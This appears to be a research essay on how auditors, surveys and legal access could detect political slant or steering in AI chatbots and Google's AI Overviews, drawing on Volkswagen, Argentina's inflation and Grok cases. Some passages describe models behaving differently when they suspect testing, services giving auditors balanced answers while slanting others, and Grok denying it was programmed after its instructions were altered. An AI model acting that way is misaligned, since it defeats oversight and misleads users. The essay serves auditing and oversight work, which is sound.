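Instead of surveying people, some companies ask a language model to answer as hundreds or thousands of imaginary respondents. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports that political campaigns are interested in simulated focus groups. Simulations appeal largely because of their price. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (AM 920 The Answer) reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 real people, and that simulated surveys cost far less.

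So far, simulated respondents seem to do best on questions whose answers are already well known. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within about two points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people, ten times as many respondents would cut the random error by about two thirds. The simulated respondents shared most of their errors because they came from the same model.

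Morris and colleagues published their results through Verasight, which surveys real people and so competes with simulations. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulations and averages of real polls with the results of 14 races. It found a typical error in the winning margin of 8.3 points for the simulations and 6.4 for the poll averages. StatSocial sells simulated respondents, and its *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* claims an average error of 3.3 points for the company's own product and 5 to 6 for opt-in panels.

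The Pew Research Center, which sells neither product, agrees with the critics. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulations estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

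Even an accurate simulation of survey respondents would be bad at detecting steering. A model can reproduce opinions recorded in past surveys, but it can't directly observe a change in opinion from last month. If its owner had slanted it against rent control, the tenants it simulates might oppose rent control too, whether or not real tenants had changed their minds.

Some polls are invented. The Axios journalist Neal Rothschild reported in *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) that a polling firm had confessed in August 2026 to faking results in two prominent races. In October, another firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted that it had fabricated data. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, found that Wedgewood's figures had reached major poll aggregators and AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. A voter who used a chatbot to check a newspaper's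 polling average could have found the same invented numbers in both. Wedgewood made its admission after the aggregator FiftyPlusOne examined its raw data and asked it to comment. Nobody could have examined that data if the firm had published only percentages.

### Surveys that start with a letter

Random sampling by post makes survey fraud much less profitable. Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random from a list covering the United States and writes to the residents, who then answer online or by phone. Nobody can volunteer or open a second account. Pew's *Q&A* estimates that a cheat using AI could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, with five fake accounts each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece. The same person could earn about $22 a month from Pew's panel, whose members take fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each.

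A panel member could still ask a chatbot what to answer. An interviewer in the room would make this harder, but face-to-face surveys take more labour, and people may be less frank about sensitive subjects. Postal recruitment also doesn't remove the usual problems of polling, such as low response rates and the need to weight answers correctly. As with the coding of old and new articles, an error matters less if it stays the same from year to year.

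Such surveys are expensive, but a government or a large foundation could afford them. At $11 each, payments for 27,200 interviews would total about $300,000, before the cost of recruiting people and running the survey. That many interviews, split equally between two groups or two years, would be enough to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

Researchers who send letters to random addresses can establish that a real person holds an opinion, but not where the opinion came from. Someone who answers a question about rent control may have discussed it with a chatbot that morning. To trace a change of opinion to the chatbot, researchers would need a comparison group it had affected less, or a record of what its owners changed and when.

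## Could outside auditors detect steering in the services themselves?

Surveys record what people think. Outsiders have to question an AI service or collect its answers to learn what it has been telling people and when that changed. Anyone can start such an audit without the company's permission, but the service may answer auditors differently from other users.

### Four kinds of audit

The simplest audit is to ask the same questions repeatedly. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected answers to more than 12,000 questions from 12 models over more than 100 days. Some models' answers fluctuated irregularly, and some changed suddenly. A sudden change gives auditors looking for steering a date to investigate.

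Fixed questions can also show whom a chatbot will help. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes a test with the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur*, which asked three chatbots to create campaigns for particular parties and candidates in the 2024 European elections. If a chatbot wrote campaigns for some parties and refused others, auditors could detect the pattern with a simple count. A company that knew the questions could make its chatbot handle them well and slant its other answers, so auditors need to keep some questions secret and reword others.

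An auditor using a single account would miss a chatbot that told tenants one thing and landlords another. Auditors can look for this with automated accounts that pose as different users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model plays each user from a short description that includes age, race, education, city and one of Pew's nine political types. This makes it easy to create many users. But simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between groups, and simulated users may do the same.

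A company can try to spot automated accounts, for example by their short histories or by internet addresses that belong to data centres, and give them unslanted answers. It could also slant its answers for only a small share of users. If that share were 1%, auditors would need about 300 varied accounts to have a 95% chance that at least one would receive slanted answers.

Real users can donate records of what they saw. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) asked ChatGPT users to copy out what the chatbot had stored about them in its memory and any standing instructions they had given it. A company would struggle to prepare special answers for people who might donate their records later, though it could make the records hard to export. Volunteers may differ from other users, and they may leave out private conversations. They also ask different questions, so differences in the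 answers may come from the wording. Auditors can avoid this by having volunteers ask the same question from their own accounts.

Auditors who have the company's cooperation can examine more than the service's answers. AISI, for instance, tests leading models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used those tests to track how easily people could catch an AI agent misbehaving, not whether a chatbot was slanted. An inspector looking for slant might find a written instruction to play down rent control, which answers alone could not prove existed, but there may be no such instruction if the slant came from training. The company also chooses what to show inspectors and can change the service the day after they visit.

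### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited the summaries that appear above Google's search results. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers' software collected the trending American searches in 19 categories from Google Trends, a public list, and ran them on Google, for a total of 55,393 searches. For each one, it opened a browser with no history, typed the query one character at a time with irregular pauses, and saved any Overview, its sources and the ordinary results.

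Trending searches are better than questions an auditor invents because they are real searches. But they were skewed toward sport, which accounted for just over half, and only 2,166 were about politics. Because Google compiles the list, a company in its position could take special care over those searches.

An Overview appeared for 13.7% of the queries overall, with a rate of 64.7% for those phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Google says it holds Overviews back on sensitive topics, but it does not publish the criteria, so outsiders can discover them only by testing. The criteria could create a slant even if every Overview were fair. For example, if Overviews appeared when people asked whether rent control reduces building, but not when they asked whether it prevents evictions, readers would hear more about one side.

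The team rated sources with a published score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of a website's credibility. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.407. The pages that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of results. But the first three links averaged slightly more than the Overviews' sources for the same queries (0.753 against 0.736), so a reader who looks only at the top links would not, on average, find more credible sources in the Overview.

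The team repeated the comparison with three other ratings. The Overviews' sources again scored higher on two of them, but the main score had been built partly from those same two ratings, so their agreement added little evidence. The third, which is based on how websites link to one another, showed no clear difference. None of these scores measures political balance, and a set of highly credible sources can still lean one way.

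Xu and colleagues then tested whether the cited pages supported the claims in the Overviews. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages.

| What the cited pages showed | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| They stated the claim directly | 84.6% |
| They supported it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| They conflicted with one another | 1.4% |
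| At least one contradicted it | 2.7% |
| None mentioned it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The true figure could be lower, because the software did not read pages on social media and video sites such as Reddit and YouTube. If those pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%.

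Timing also caused errors. In the climate category, only 48% of claims appeared to have support, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the software saved them. Auditors who want to check an answer against its sources have to save both at the same time.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and even a high error rate does not show a slant. To look for a slant, someone would have to check which side the errors favour. In politics, 93.7% of claims had support. If political Overviews were of average length, about 130 claims lacked support, few enough for people to read in a day or two. If every one of those claims helped one side or the other, a split more uneven than about 77 to 53 would be unlikely to arise by chance. This check would still miss a slant created by leaving information out.

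### The steps that AI performed

Ordinary software collected the Overviews and looked up the credibility scores. The team used Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, to split the Overviews into claims and decide whether the sources supported them. Google's Overviews run on a version of Gemini, so no model checked its own output, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, checked samples of both steps. In 100 Overviews, Grok had extracted 1,379 claims, of which 24 broke the team's rules, usually because they made no sense on their own. It had also missed 273 facts, about one in six. These omissions have little effect on the overall error rate if the missed facts resemble the extracted ones. They would matter more in an audit for slant, because a model that tended to skip facts favourable to tenants would distort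 the result.

The students also reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each row of the table, and agreed with 98. Both errors were among the 40 claims that Grok had marked as supported, and both overstated the support. These may have been small errors, such as calling vague support direct, and a sample of 40 is too small to show how common larger ones are. But if 5% of all the claims marked as supported had no support, the share of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%.

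The students judged each claim against the references Grok had matched to it, so if Grok missed a relevant passage in another source, they could have missed it too. The check would be more independent if people checked a few dozen claims against all the sources, without seeing Grok's verdicts or which references it had chosen.

Other auditors can also repeat the work with different tools, because Xu and colleagues published their code and data. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audited Overviews on medical questions using HallOumi, an openly available claim checker, and compared the answers with physicians' criteria for a good answer. Those criteria provide a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on which pages Google cites.

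### Answers that vary by user and by day

Many audits send their questions through a company's API instead of its public chatbot, because this is cheap and easy to automate. The chatbot may behave differently, since the company can add instructions, web search and stored information about the user. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that results carry over. It cites research in which the same question got different answers through an API and in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. An audit through the API could therefore miss a slant that came from an instruction only the public chatbot receives.

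An assistant's answers can also depend on earlier parts of the conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their politics while discussing abortion and then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns mirrored the identity the user had shown on abortion. An auditor who opened a new conversation for every question would have missed this.

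Answers also change from one day to the next. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots repeatedly scored the same list of actions and reforms in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For every chatbot, the gap between scores from consecutive days was larger than the gap between two scores from the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. News may have contributed, because the chatbots could search the web.

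Asking a question many times on one day will not average out a change that affects the whole day. If an auditor collects R answers on each of D days, the random variation in the average is

variance of the average = V(day) ÷ D + V(answer) ÷ (D × R)

where V(day) is the variance between days and V(answer) the variance between answers on the same day. Take standard deviations of 0.3 points between days and 0.6 within a day. Sixty answers from a single day would give an average with a typical error of 0.31 points. Two answers a day for 30 days would cost the same and cut the error to 0.09. The drawback is that a monthly average can hide the date of a sudden change, so auditors should also look at the daily scores.

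### Silent updates and suspicious models

A company can replace a model, or change its written instructions as xAI has done with Grok, without telling users. Auditors can detect such changes by questioning a chatbot every day. In the same midterm study, Mistral's scores for presidential actions differed more the further apart in time they were, with the gap growing from 0.67 points to about 1.0, mostly because of one change to its system in the middle of the month. The other chatbots could read the same news but showed no such steady rise, so events probably don't explain it. The scores alone can't show whether a company intended an update to change political answers.

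To detect a change in a service, auditors need a record of its answers from before the change. The abortion and gun study used the same script to compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, and the two releases differed both in which users got an opinion and in what the opinion was. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can ask it new questions, and auditors have only the answers that were recorded.

A single model, GPT-5.5, scored all the answers in the study. A constant bias in its scores would cancel out in a comparison of the two releases, but it would still distort a claim about either release's own position.

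Models may also suspect they are being tested, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in pre-release tests. This weakens an audit even if the company is honest, because a misaligned model could give balanced answers whenever questions looked like a test, as long lists of neatly worded political questions probably do. Records donated by real users are the best protection, since those users were not testing the model.

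Auditors can measure how much these obstacles matter by planting a slant themselves. One team could train or instruct an open-weight model to slant its answers against rent control only for certain users or on certain days, and a second team would then try to find the slant.

### Legal access to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main legal route to data that a company would not volunteer. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, open internal data to approved researchers, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the companies select their own auditors. Those auditors also examine whether a company has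 met its legal duties, a broader and vaguer question than whether its answers about housing lean one way.

Researchers may therefore get further than the official auditors. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two kinds of access. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and whether a company's measures against them are adequate. Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, a right to the service's publicly accessible data. That right is probably less useful for chatbots than for social networks, because a chatbot's answers are normally visible to only one person.

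The law already covers AI search. Google's search engine was among the first services subject to its extra duties, and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

EU rules that can help outside researchers get data from online services are only now being extended to chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The extra duties start to apply in January 2027, so in early December 2026 researchers could not yet use them to get data from OpenAI.

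It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT they will cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but the chatbot answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to its search service, but they expect the Commission's supervision to settle this only gradually. The legal scholar Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible and likewise thinks its effects will depend on how the Commission applies it. If the duties covered only answers that use web search, a company could keep those balanced and slant the ones its model gives without searching.

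Even a dated list of changes to a company's model or instructions, with a description of each change, would help auditors a great deal. They could then match a sudden change in the answers to its cause instead of guessing. No one has yet tested whether the DSA entitles researchers to such a list from a chatbot company. Xu and colleagues ask for something similar for Overviews, either an interface designed for audits or an agreement to share data, because collecting 40 days of measurements took them a lot of engineering.

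### From slanted answers to changed opinions

A well-designed audit can establish that a service's answers lean one way, by how much and since when, but it cannot show that the public's views have changed. Xu and colleagues did not measure what people did with the Overviews or whether the errors changed anyone's beliefs. They cite an experiment in which AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes, and a field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Both experiments make an effect on real searchers more plausible, but neither measured the effect of the errors in these Overviews.

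The size of any effect on the public depends on facts that an audit does not collect, such as how many people ask the chatbot about an issue. Suppose a slanted chatbot lowered support for the housing bill by three percentage points among people who asked about it. If 10% of adults asked, national support would fall by 0.3 points. If half of adults asked, it would fall by 1.5 points. The results of an audit of the chatbot's answers would be the same in both cases.

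An audit can still make a survey much more informative. If daily test questions showed that a chatbot's answers turned against the bill on 15 March, researchers would know to compare its users with non-users before and after that date. A fall in support among users alone would be much stronger evidence of the chatbot's influence than a fall in the national polls.

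## How were hidden distortions exposed in the past?

A company whose chatbot gave auditors balanced answers and everyone else slanted ones would be doing what Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Outsiders caught Volkswagen and have caught other distortions that the usual check missed. Each time, they had evidence for comparison that the distortion had not affected.

### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

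Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emission limits in a laboratory test, in which it runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In 2006, Volkswagen managers realised they could not build a diesel that would both meet a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can worsen asthma, and attract enough American buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the test sequence and weakened the emission controls when the car was not being tested. In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen accepted that some engineers had objected, and that a manager had approved the software anyway and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The company and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 cars with software of this kind.

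Laboratory tests could not catch Volkswagen's defeat device because the company knew the test in advance. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and another 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, the same two cars had emitted about half and just over a third of the limit. The third car was a BMW, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. It stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, so faulty equipment probably did not explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

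Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the research team, explains that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) commissioned the work to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible. The researchers had not set out to catch anyone. Their contract was worth about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

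Researchers measured the gap in the spring of 2013, but finding its cause took more than two years. European researchers had already measured diesel cars emitting four to seven times the limit on the road, and the cause could have been innocent, because the equipment that removes NOx works poorly when the exhaust is too cool, as it often is in city traffic. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusion about cheating and warned against generalising from three cars. When regulators asked Volkswagen about the results, its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that kept the software's purpose hidden.

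In one instance, asking the company made matters worse. In March 2015, ten months after the report on the road tests, Audi employees assured California's regulator that the group's larger diesel engines did not have the same problem. The regulator approved the new models the next day, although those engines also had cheating software.

The truth came out partly because regulators had some power over Volkswagen. They threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale.

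### Prices and lights that governments did not control

Argentina's government also controlled the usual check, the official inflation figures, but many people doubted them from the start. In January 2007, when inflation was politically embarrassing, the government took over the national statistics office and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10% that year, while surveys found that people expected inflation to reach 30%. Private economists and provincial governments published their own, higher figures. The government rejected these as products of small, unrepresentative samples, a criticism that was difficult to refute without a larger sample.

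The economist Alberto Cavallo answered that objection with software that recorded the price of every product on supermarkets' websites each day. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compared these prices with official figures for the same kinds of goods from October 2007 to March 2011. Annual inflation averaged 20.14% online and 8.38% in the official figures. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

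Supermarket websites might have been a poor guide to inflation everywhere, so Cavallo also tried the method in countries whose statistics were less disputed.

| Country | Average annual inflation online | Official figure for comparable goods |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The results for Brazil and Colombia were also close. In Argentina, the gap remained when Cavallo used a different supermarket, looked only at goods under price controls, or copied the official basket of basic foods. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the price of that basket jumped online but barely moved in the official figures.

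Most of the time, however, the false figures rose and fell with the real ones. The two sets of monthly figures were more closely correlated in Argentina than in any of the other four countries. Anyone who checked only whether the official index moved in the right direction would have been reassured. Cavallo could reproduce the official index almost exactly by taking a third of the online inflation rate. He suggests that officials changed the totals at the end, which only a handful of people would have seen, instead of altering thousands of individual prices.

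The government tried to suppress rival measurements. Cavallo (2021) notes in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* that it had tried to identify the shops where the statistics office collected prices. In February 2011, several economists received letters imposing large fines and threatening them with jail if they kept publishing estimates, and most stopped. Seven provinces, which depended on the government for money, announced that they would stop too. Cavallo was much harder to stop because he worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collected prices remotely. But he couldn't make the government correct its figures, and the manipulation lasted until 2015.

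Argentina was unusual in having a free enough press and enough independent economists for people to dispute the figures. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* notes that the Soviet Union executed the officials who ran its 1937 census because the leadership disliked the results. In such a country, no domestic expert can safely check the government's account of the economy.

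Growing economies usually get brighter at night, and satellites record that light whatever a government reports. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez used this to test official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The results suggest that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. For example, if an increase in light typically went with 3% growth in democracies, an autocracy with the same increase would report about 4%.

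This evidence is less direct than a measurement of exhaust, because light is only a rough guide to output and the relationship between the two could differ between countries even if none of them misreported. An autocracy might have more factories, for example, or be at a different stage of electrification. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices could not explain the gap. The gap was also larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Governments have a clear motive to exaggerate growth before an election, and it is hard to see why an election would change street lighting in a way that widened the gap.

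The 35% is an average, so it can't show that any particular country lied in any particular year. It also measures overstatement relative to democracies, so it leaves out any overstatement that all governments share.

### Two failures of AI that people could see

Apple launched its AI news summaries in Britain in December 2024, and within days they produced a false headline under the BBC's name. The iPhone feature, which condensed several alerts from a news app into one, falsely told some users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never said so. It reported at the time that the other two items in the same alert were accurate, so nothing in the alert showed which item was false.

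Readers often rely on a familiar news organisation's name when deciding what to trust, so the BBC's name made this error more convincing. Each phone also produced its own summaries, so the BBC had no list of the ones that appeared under its name. Once it learned of the false alert, though, it needed only its own headline to confirm the error. The BBC complained to Apple, which did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. By then there had been other false alerts, including one that named the winner of a darts final before the match took place. On 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the complaint, Apple announced that it was suspending its news summaries. They later returned with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

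Finding another problem in Apple's system took an organised search. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics had Apple's model summarise 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the character was white, 64% if Black, and more than 80% if Hispanic or Asian. A newspaper that compared one summary with its article would have found nothing false, because the pattern appeared only across many summaries. Real news alerts may differ somewhat, since the stories were invented and AI Forensics reached the model through Apple's tools for software developers. The test also does not show when the pattern began.

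Grok's distortion was even more obvious than the false headline. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Users could notice this without an archive or a survey because they knew what they had asked. Grok's replies on X are also public, so people could see it happening in many conversations at once. Public conversations with Grok were already common. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025.

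The company, xAI, explained the next evening that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's written instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process. When a CNBC journalist asked Grok, it denied being programmed to promote such ideas, according to eWeek. This was like asking Reid's possibly dishonest man whether he was honest, but in this case the public soon learned that the reassuring answer was worthless.

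Outsiders still depended on xAI for the explanation, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* notes that the company did not say who had made the change. Afterward, xAI published Grok's instructions, which makes changes to them easier to spot but would not reveal a slant that came from training. The new instruction might have lasted much longer if it had affected only questions about South Africa, because the people asking would have expected an answer about South Africa.

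### What made the comparisons work

| Distortion | What exposed it | Time from start to exposure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's emissions | Measurements on the road | About five years | Volkswagen admitted it two years later |
| Argentina's inflation | Prices on shops' websites | Doubts within months, a daily online index in just over a year | The false figures continued until 2015 |
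| Autocracies' growth | Lights seen from space | Decades, for the oldest figures | Governments still produce their own figures |
| Apple's false BBC alert | The BBC's own headline | Days | Apple suspended news summaries after about five weeks |
| Grok's added subject | The users' own questions | Hours | xAI explained it the next day |

Much of the evidence that exposed past distortions was produced for other purposes. Supermarkets post prices to sell food, cities light their streets so that people can see, and the BBC writes headlines for its readers. People who want to hide something prepare for the checks they expect, and Volkswagen had not prepared for a study meant to show Europeans that diesels could be clean.

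But an unrelated purpose is useful mainly because it makes the evidence hard for the distorter to change. Cavallo's index was openly a check on the government, which knew about it but could not easily change it. Governments can also influence data produced for other purposes. Argentina's government controlled the prices of 597 products in the largest supermarket at one time or another, so it had some influence even over the prices on the shop's own website. Cavallo found that these prices rose quickly whenever the controls ended, so the controls did not spoil the measurement.

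A reference point that exposes a distortion once may not work again, because the company being checked can learn to recognize it. In 2013, Volkswagen approved a change to its software so that it detected emissions tests from the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. An AI company could likewise learn which archives, survey panels or donated conversations outsiders relied on, and make sure that those showed no distortion.

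Reference points do not have to be very accurate, as long as their errors are unrelated to the distortion. Night lights measure an economy much more crudely than a well-run statistics office could, but they are still useful because satellites' errors don't grow before elections. Similarly, people who code news articles by hand may be slow and inconsistent, but they can still reveal a slant if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's.

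In the first three cases, the investigators also tested their reference points in settings where the results were less open to dispute. Thompson and colleagues compared the portable equipment with laboratory instruments, Cavallo tried his method in four other countries, and Martínez used democracies as the standard for autocracies. Without such tests, Volkswagen could have blamed the equipment and Argentina's government could have blamed the websites. Someone who measured slant in AI answers would need a similar test, such as trying the method on texts that people had deliberately slanted, before dismissing a company's denial.

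### How far the comparison with AI goes

People can measure NOx, prices and light without agreeing about politics. A driver who loves Volkswagen and one who hates it would read the same number from the equipment. No instrument shows how a summary of the housing bill should divide its space between evictions and construction. Pollsters can measure support for the bill, but they have no correct level to compare it with, whereas NOx readings can be compared with a legal limit.

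Skewed emphasis can sometimes be detected without knowing the right amount of emphasis. AI Forensics used equal treatment as its standard, so it only had to assume that how often a news summary mentions ethnicity should not depend so much on which ethnicity it is. The same approach could show whether a chatbot criticises one party more than another for identical conduct. It works less well for rent control, because the arguments for and against it are not equivalent. If most of the good evidence were on one side, a fair summary would favour that side, and people who disagreed about the evidence would disagree about whether the summary was fair.

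Larger distortions were also easier to expose. Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 35 times the limit, so a few drives in a few cars were enough. Argentina's real inflation rate was about 2.4 times the official one, and Cavallo needed a few years of prices from one large shop to show this convincingly. The autocracies' overstatement of 35% is visible only in an average over many countries and years.

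A subtle slant in AI output would probably resemble the autocracies' figures more than Volkswagen's cars. Researchers might establish that chatbots from one group of companies favoured their owners' interests more than others did, but be unable to prove it of any one company. That finding would be useful, but a company accused on such evidence could deny it much more easily than Volkswagen could. Apple's false headline and Grok's change of subject are poor guides to this kind of slant because each could be noticed in a single answer.

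### The cases nobody caught

A list of exposed distortions leaves out those never exposed, so it makes the past look more encouraging than it was. Suppose 20 of 100 distortions are crude and 80 are subtle, and people catch 90% of the crude ones but only 5% of the subtle ones. They would catch 18 crude ones and four subtle ones. Someone who studied those 22 would conclude that most distortions are crude and that people usually catch them, although 78 of the 100 would have gone unnoticed.

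The times to exposure have the same problem. Volkswagen's admission came after seven years, but a distortion that began in the same year and is still hidden would not be in the table, so the listed times may understate how long distortions usually last. The five cases also can't show that an outside reference point is usually enough to expose a distortion. All five had one because that is how they were exposed, and there may be many other distortions for which a good reference point existed but nobody thought to check it.

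Diesel cars give some idea of how many cases can go unexposed. In 1998, long before the Volkswagen case, West Virginia University researchers helped expose similar devices in heavy-duty engines. By 2014, US rules required road checks for those engines but still not for cars. The ICCT reports that research after the Volkswagen case found excess emissions at many manufacturers, and estimates that 16 million diesel cars with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe in 2025. Suspicious emissions do not prove that a manufacturer cheated, but someone who had counted only the exposed cases in 2014 would have badly underestimated the problem.

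People found these cars by testing many models, including ones that nobody had complained about. Martínez likewise examined countries in general, not just those already under suspicion, and AI Forensics tested a system that was known for a different kind of mistake. Searches like these show how common distortions are better than a collection of scandals does, though they can find only what their instruments can measure.

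Researchers can even estimate how much such searches miss, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams separately look for slants in the same AI services. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's slants. If the teams work independently, it probably found about a quarter of all the slants, which makes about 60 in total. Together the teams have found 30, so roughly another 30 remain.

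The estimate depends on that independence. If both teams searched with the same model, they would tend to find the same slants. If 12 slants appeared on both lists instead of five, the calculation would give a total of 25, of which the teams would already have found 23. They would believe they had found nearly all the slants, when they might have found only those that the model could detect.

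## Which proposals would keep some checks independent of AI?

Two teams that use the same model to search for slants may miss the same ones. Researchers have proposed several tools and institutions that could make this less likely. To judge whether a proposal would help, a society needs to know what the tool or institution would detect, whether it would still rely on AI, and who would maintain it.

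### Tools that trace claims and rate speakers

Some of the most detailed proposals use AI heavily. In its *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes five tools that near-term AI could power. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) invited others to start building them in *Some tools for collective epistemics*. One tool would extend Community Notes to the whole web, and another would highlight misleading rhetoric as people read. The other three, provenance tracing, reliability tracking and tests of AI honesty, bear more directly on steering.

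A provenance tool would break a document into single claims, trace each claim's citations back to the original data, and show the reader the chain. Suppose a reader finds five articles saying that housing starts in a neighbouring city fell 12% after it capped rents. If the tool showed that all five took the figure from the same press release by builders, she would know to count them as one source. This would help because readers can seldom discover such links by themselves.

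AI would extract the claims and guess at links that writers did not state, but a person could open any cited page and see whether the figure was there. Long chains would need more of this checking, because an AI that followed each link correctly 95% of the time would get all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time. The tool also can't usually trace what a chatbot absorbed in training. Forethought suggests treating AI answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give companies a reason to provide sources. But following citations wouldn't lead the reader to a relevant fact that all five articles left out.

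A related proposal, the "full epistemic stack", would keep a shared record of observations, claims and the links between them, and leave people to decide which sources to trust. AI would do most of the clerical work, and institutions like public libraries might maintain the records for different subjects. Keeping the links separate from judgements about trust would help limit reliance on AI, because people can check a random sample of links much more easily than a single trust score.

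Reliability tracking would use a language model to score public figures on their past statements. The model would judge whether a person's factual claims matched primary sources, whether their predictions came true and whether they kept their promises. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. The scores for predictions would depend least on the model's opinions, because predictions can be checked against what happened. For disputed facts, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the subject as controversial. If users chose the sources, people on opposite sides of a dispute could each get ratings that confirmed what they already believed.

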